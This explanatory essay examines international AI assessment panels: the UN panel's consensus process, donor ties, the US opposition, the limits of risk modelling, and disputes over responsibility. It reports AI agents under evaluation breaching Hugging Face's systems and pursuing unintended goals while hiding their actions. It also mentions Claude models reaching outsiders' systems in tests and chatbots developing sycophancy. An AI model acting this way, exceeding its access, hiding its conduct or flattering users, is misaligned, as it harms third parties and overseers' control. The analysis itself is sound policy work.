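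The panel handles disagreements in the research better than those among its own members. Its mandate is to document both consensus and dispute, but it presents the text as a "broad consensus" without showing where members differed. Ressa told the General Assembly that consensus among 40 scientists pushes a text towards the centre, and that the result was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Readers cannot tell from the text how much further the members' concerns went. Tucker and colleagues accused the panel of smoothing over disagreement and asked it to use calibrated terms for confidence and uncertainty, as the IPCC does.

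The criticism is less fair to the panel's treatment of published research. On jobs, for example, the panel reports both a relative fall of roughly 15% in employment among young US workers in exposed occupations and Danish data that show almost no effect. The economic forecasts it presents range from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to a scenario in which output rises tenfold while wages fall sharply. It also lists questions it cannot yet answer confidently, including how much AI increases the risk of engineered pandemics.

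The panel wrote the report for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The panel's mandate required it to present its findings there. The United Nations (2026) announced that more than 30 panel members would attend. The report was meant to give governments a common scientific starting point, but they did not have to adopt it. In June, El Salvador, which co-chaired the dialogue with Estonia, had said that the panel would supply evidence and governments would discuss what to do about it.

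At the June briefing, the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, asked whether the report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations". The panel is not allowed to prescribe policy, so it could offer options and evidence but not the advice the bloc wanted. The European Union asked how the panel could, without exceeding its mandate, tell governments that its findings pointed to a need for action. The panel's full report for the next dialogue, in New York in May 2027, will show how it handles this.

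### The first thematic brief

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. The panel published a brief on the incident on 21 September, two months after OpenAI disclosed it.

According to the United Nations, the panel found that three conditions for losing control of AI had occurred together in a real system: a goal its developers did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. The panel was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they do. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also did not treat the uncertainty as a reason to expect AI systems to stay controllable.

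Two months is fast for any international scientific body, and it weakens the assumption that a UN process must be slow. The panel could move this quickly because governments did not have to approve the text. Oweke notes that thematic briefs also get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, and the panel released this one in an "advance unedited version" as world leaders gathered in New York.

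Two days later, Bengio attended a Security Council meeting on AI and international security. The UN can offer this kind of prompt access, which a separate expert report cannot easily match. The panel had suggested in the brief that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, although its mandate excludes military AI.

### Ties to companies and donors

Although the panel is independent of governments, it has ties to industry. Oweke counts four of the 40 members whose main jobs are at large US technology firms. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) names two of them, Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft. These four know things about AI development that outsiders do not. But they also help write the UN panel's text, whereas companies only comment on the Safety Report. Four people cannot impose a finding on the other 36, but because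 the panel works by consensus, they may be able to soften one.

All members serve in a personal capacity. At the June briefing, the European Union asked how the panel managed conflicts of interest in practice. When the preliminary report came out, Tucker and colleagues found no declarations of members' interests. By contrast, they noted, the European Medicines Agency puts members' declarations in a searchable database, and the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports. Even the IPCC, which keeps its authors' forms confidential, has a standing committee to review them.

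The panel lists its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic fund whose money came from technology. It does not disclose amounts or conditions. The Omidyar Network announced in 2024 that it had bought shares in Anthropic, according to a *Guardian* disclosure quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation. Anthropic's models feature prominently in the preliminary report's discussion of cybersecurity.

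On 25 September 2026, four days after the brief appeared, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest in response. In July it had described the panel's members as "independent of any government, company or institution".

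None of this shows that a donor or an employer changed a finding, and Tucker and colleagues said in July that the missing disclosures were not evidence of capture. The panel's first brief also criticized OpenAI. But governments gave up the right to check the panel's text on the understanding that its members would be independent. Without published declarations, governments have to take that independence on trust.

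## The case against copying the climate panel

Some critics oppose any AI panel, even one whose members all fully declare their interests. Jessica Melugin of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, made this case for Fox News in late 2023, in response to Schmidt's call for an IPCC for AI. Her central argument is "the knowledge problem", which is that engineers, users and entrepreneurs each know something about where AI is going, and no small group can collect all of that knowledge and plan around it. A hospital that tries an AI tool, for example, learns things that nobody will publish. Melugin therefore doubts that better information would keep regulators from making bad predictions, and would rather rely on markets.

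This argument works better against planning than against assessment. A panel that reviews research does not plan anything, and a government can read its report and still decide to leave the industry alone. Melugin accepts that lawmakers would benefit from understanding AI better. But she has a point about forecasts. Suleyman and Schmidt wanted estimates of where AI would be in three years, which depends on what thousands of engineers and customers do next, and a committee has no special knowledge of that.

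Melugin also complains that politicians shape the IPCC's final text. That is true of the summaries, but no government approves the wording of the Safety Report or the UN panel's reports.

In *AI hysteria is out of control*, an October 2023 article for the British online magazine Spiked, Norman Lewis called the IPCC a "debate-ender" that had shielded climate policy from democratic challenge. He feared that an AI panel would also shut down debate, and that it would give most weight to the most frightening voices, because experts were the main source of the alarm. He cited Ian Hogarth, who chaired the UK government's AI taskforce and had written that "God-like AI" might destroy the human race. Lewis thought such warnings made governments dependent on the people who issued them, and that the licences those people proposed would protect the existing technology giants.

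Three years later the debate remains open. The US government still rejects the emphasis on risk, and academics attack the UN panel in public. At the General Assembly in September 2026, 128 of 194 speeches mentioned AI, compared with five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Lewis's view that AI was "a million miles away" from acting on the world without supervision also looks dated now. According to Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026), OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 and carried out about 17,600 actions over five days. The break-in does not prove Hogarth right about extinction. Lewis's worry about official consensus still has some force against the UN panel, which publishes no individual dissents, but less against the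 Safety Report, which publishes them.

### Why the United States refused

The United States rejected both bodies in February 2026. It had commented on drafts of the Safety Report but declined to sign the final version.

The United States publicly explained its opposition to the UN panel. When the 40 proposed members came before the General Assembly on 12 February, the US delegation asked for a recorded vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* gives the result as 117 in favour, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 member states did not vote. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia.

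Lauren Lovelace, who spoke for the US mission, called the panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and competence. She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. She also said the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and objected to the "non-transparent way" the UN had chosen the members, according to the Associated Press report *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

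Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, gave a broader reason a few days later at the AI summit in New Delhi. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he argued that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He described climate and equity as "risk-focused obsessions" that become excuses for bureaucracy. An administration with this view of climate policy has a reason to refuse a panel that resembles the IPCC. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* records that in 2025 he had also called existential risk an "ideological fixation".

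The panel has no power to govern or even to recommend a policy, but American officials worry more about where it might lead. Kratsios told the Security Council in September that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". They have some grounds for this worry, since the panel reports to a UN dialogue on governance, and on the day of the vote the main bloc of developing countries called for "comprehensive international frameworks" for AI.

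Still, a government can accept evidence and reject the policy that others draw from it. The United States did much the same with the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming. It also cooperates on AI when the subject is narrow enough. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said in June 2026 that the administration was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance" but saw value in working with other countries on some security threats. By October the United States had a limited agreement with China on AI incidents. Shared evidence about incidents would make such an agreement easier to carry out.

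The evidence for the complaint about how the UN chose the panel is more mixed. Guterres said that three UN bodies had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. But Ukraine, which supports the panel, abstained because it believed the Russian member had close links to state institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. The United Kingdom voted in favour but urged the members to publish their rules for using evidence and handling disagreement, which a government could want without sharing the American view of the UN.

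### Risk without probabilities

Other critics accept the idea of an assessment but doubt that the IPCC's methods suit AI. Climate scientists can state likelihoods because they have well-tested physics and long temperature records, and AI researchers have no equivalent of either. *How the global community can come together to understand AI’s risks*, a late 2024 article on the OECD's AI website, points out that AI research has no widely accepted method of long-term forecasting. In surveys, experts' estimates of when AI will reach a given level of capability can differ by decades or even centuries.

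*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, explains that borrowing methods from engineering does not solve the problem. To estimate the chance of a nuclear accident, engineers break the accident down into smaller failures, give each one a probability and combine the probabilities. US regulators first did this on a large scale in 1975. Suppose that a reactor overheats only if two pumps fail together, that each pump fails one time in 100, and that one failure does not make the other more likely. The probability of overheating is then 1/100 × 1/100, or one in 10,000.

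That sum needs a list of the ways a system can fail and a number for each. Frontier AI has no such list, because people use it for almost anything, in settings nobody can specify in advance. Jackson and colleagues found that most research on catastrophic AI risk describes scenarios without a systematic way to estimate their probability. One alternative is a Bayesian network, a map of causes and effects in which a new test result or incident changes the estimates that depend on it. But experts have to supply many of the starting numbers and find it hard to give reliable ones. Companies following the European Union's code of practice are supposed to use "state of the art" methods for modelling risk, but Jackson and colleagues found no agreement on what those are.

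The two AI panels have left out the probabilities they cannot support. Bengio's team used scenarios instead, and the UN panel declined to estimate the likelihood of extinction. This is honest, but it leaves governments without the number they most want.

AI differs less from climate than it first appears to. Both AI panels could use the IPCC's confidence scale, which doesn't require probabilities. Jackson and colleagues restrict their argument to catastrophic misuse and some kinds of loss of control. Ordinary statistics work as well for AI's effects on employment or exam results as they do for anything else.

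### Data that companies hold

The IPCC relies mostly on public and academic research. In AI, companies own the leading models and much of the data on how people use them. The OECD article cites a review that found major developers publish almost nothing about their models' effects. By 2022, more than 70% of new AI PhDs went to industry and fewer than 20% stayed in academia, down from 42% in 2011.

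The UN panel's brief on the Hugging Face breach shows how much a panel can still do. The panel did not have to rely on one company's account, because OpenAI disclosed the incident, Hugging Face published its own timeline, and METR, a group that evaluates AI models, issued a report.

But this case was unusual because the agents attacked another company, which kept its own records. If a model misbehaves entirely inside its developer's systems, outsiders may learn of it only if the developer tells them. Neither panel can demand the data. At the Security Council in September, Bengio and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for an international system for reporting incidents, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Such a system would help a panel more than any change to its own procedures, but governments and companies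 would have to build it.

### A field that outruns its reports

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test in which AI systems must work out the rules of unfamiliar, game-like environments. People could solve all of them, while the best models scored under 1%. By November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% on the standard setup, according to the foundation, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79%, according to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz.

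The whole rise happened between the 2026 Safety Report's evidence cut-off and the UN panel's first full report. An IPCC cycle would be far too slow to track a technology that changes this fast, and even a yearly report can miss most of a major advance.

*Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, predicted that international bodies seeking consensus would be unable to keep up. They have done better than that so far, with the Safety Report's updates and the UN panel's quick brief on the Hugging Face breach. But the brief dealt with one event that had already happened. Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) asked whether the new UN bodies could warn of a catastrophe before it happened, and nothing those bodies have published yet shows whether they can.

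A panel does not need to follow every test, though. A model's score on puzzles is weak evidence of whether it can help someone build a weapon. Reporting how fast abilities are changing and which of the panel's findings will soon be out of date matters more.

### Rivalry between states

Climate change divides governments too, as the disputes over the IPCC's summaries show, but no single government can cut off the data because many countries measure the atmosphere. The most capable AI models come from companies in the United States and China, and both governments treat AI as a contest. In New Delhi, Kratsios promoted American technology as the "gold standard". ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned the Security Council in September against unnamed powers seeking "digital hegemony".

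The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) notes that China does not object to international oversight within the UN. The day before the Security Council met, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026).

Both panels have published despite this. China backed the 2026 Safety Report, and the UN panel has both American and Chinese members. The strongest reason not to copy the climate panel's line-by-line approval is that it would have given the United States and China a veto over the summary.

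The drawback is weaker political legitimacy. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, has accepted neither report as a basis for its decisions. The ban on covering military AI has also left a gap. France argued at the Security Council that AI spreads cyber, biological and chemical expertise that people can use for peaceful or harmful ends, so a panel cannot easily assess the civilian risks and ignore the military ones.

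### Who is responsible for what AI does

A third group of critics accepts the UN panel but objects to how it describes AI. In *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) argued in July that the panel wrote about AI as if nobody had made it. The IPCC states plainly that human activity causes global warming, and Salvaggio wanted the UN panel to be as plain about human responsibility for AI.

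Much of the argument concerns definitions. In 2019 the OECD defined AI systems as pursuing "human-defined objectives" and as "designed" to operate with some autonomy. It dropped "human-defined" and "designed" in 2023, and the EU restored "designed" in its AI Act the following year. The UN panel defines AI as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", and mentions neither designers nor objectives.

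Salvaggio found the same habit in the panel's examples. The panel wrote that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", a tendency to flatter and agree with users. In Salvaggio's account, companies strengthened this tendency by training models on people's ratings of their answers, and executives then released the products. If a government knows which training method or business decision caused a problem, it has something it can change.

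The comparison with climate is looser than Salvaggio suggests. Climate scientists had to establish that people, rather than natural variation, were causing most of the warming. Nobody disputes that companies build AI models, but it is still unclear why a model behaves in ways its developers did not choose, and naming the developer does not explain that. The panel also wrote that "design and deployment decisions" are the primary drivers of harm, a line Salvaggio quotes with approval. But the criticism of the wording is fair, and the panel could address it by naming who trained or released a system whenever it describes what the system did.

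The panel partly did this in its September brief by explaining that words such as "goal" and "cheat" did not imply a humanlike mind and that the behaviour followed from "deliberate corporate choices". Tucker and colleagues argued in their October article that this disclaimer was not enough. The panel still wrote that agents "willingly took the risk" of losing their reward for the benefit of other agents, which reads motives into generated text.

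Tucker and colleagues disagreed with the panel's diagnosis as well as its language. The panel treated the breach mainly as misalignment, meaning that AI agents pursued goals their developers did not intend. Tucker and colleagues argued that OpenAI gave its agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and enforced few limits. In their view, the system did what OpenAI had built it to do, and the breach was a failure of security and oversight. They argued that corporate liability already gives governments grounds to act without settling the dispute over extinction. The panel had discussed liability but thought it would be hard to prove causation, define reasonable care and cover losses too large for one firm.

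The two explanations are compatible, because a company can be negligent in how it tests a system that also pursues goals nobody intended. Other incidents do not settle which problem matters more. Stanciuc notes that Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached outsiders' systems during similar tests. The panel's defenders could take this as a sign that current training methods produce such behaviour, while Tucker and colleagues could take it as a sign that several companies test carelessly. Researchers could learn more by giving agents a legitimate way to finish or abandon the task and seeing whether they still break out. If they rarely did, better security and liability would solve much of the problem, but if they often did, governments would also need the research on training that the panel emphasised.

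### The chair's advocacy

*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, given on 23 September 2026, two days after the brief appeared, called for governments to license frontier AI, as they do medicine, aviation and nuclear energy, and to make liability insurance compulsory. Bengio said developers should have to show independent experts that a system was safe before training it and again before deploying it. Salvaggio's complaint about missing human responsibility does not fit this speech, because Bengio directly blamed the companies and described their race as "the product of choices".

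Both of the bodies he leads must stay neutral on policy, including licensing. Lewis had warned that licensing would protect large technology companies.

It is unclear in what capacity he spoke. Xinhua, The Next Web and Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) all introduced him as co-chair of the UN panel. He never mentioned the panel in his text, but he did not say that he was speaking only for himself. When he addressed the Council a year earlier, before the panel had members, he spoke as a professor and as the director of LawZero, his AI safety organisation.

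The ambiguity matters because Bengio's message was stronger than the panel's. He told the Council that the dangers were "real and imminent", though he added that the future was uncertain and debated. The panel's brief contained no position on how likely the worst outcomes were. A diplomat who knew Bengio as the panel's co-chair could easily have thought that his judgment was a scientific finding and that the panel had recommended the licences he called for.

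A chair can hold strong views and still oversee a fair assessment. The neutrality rule covers what a panel publishes, and a rule that silenced its leaders would drive away many of the people who know the subject best. On the UN panel, 39 other members can resist a chair who pushes the text towards a favoured policy. The risk is greater at the Safety Report, whose chair has no colleagues of equal authority. He should have told the Security Council that he was speaking only as a researcher, as he had in his February interview, because confusion about his role could do more harm there.
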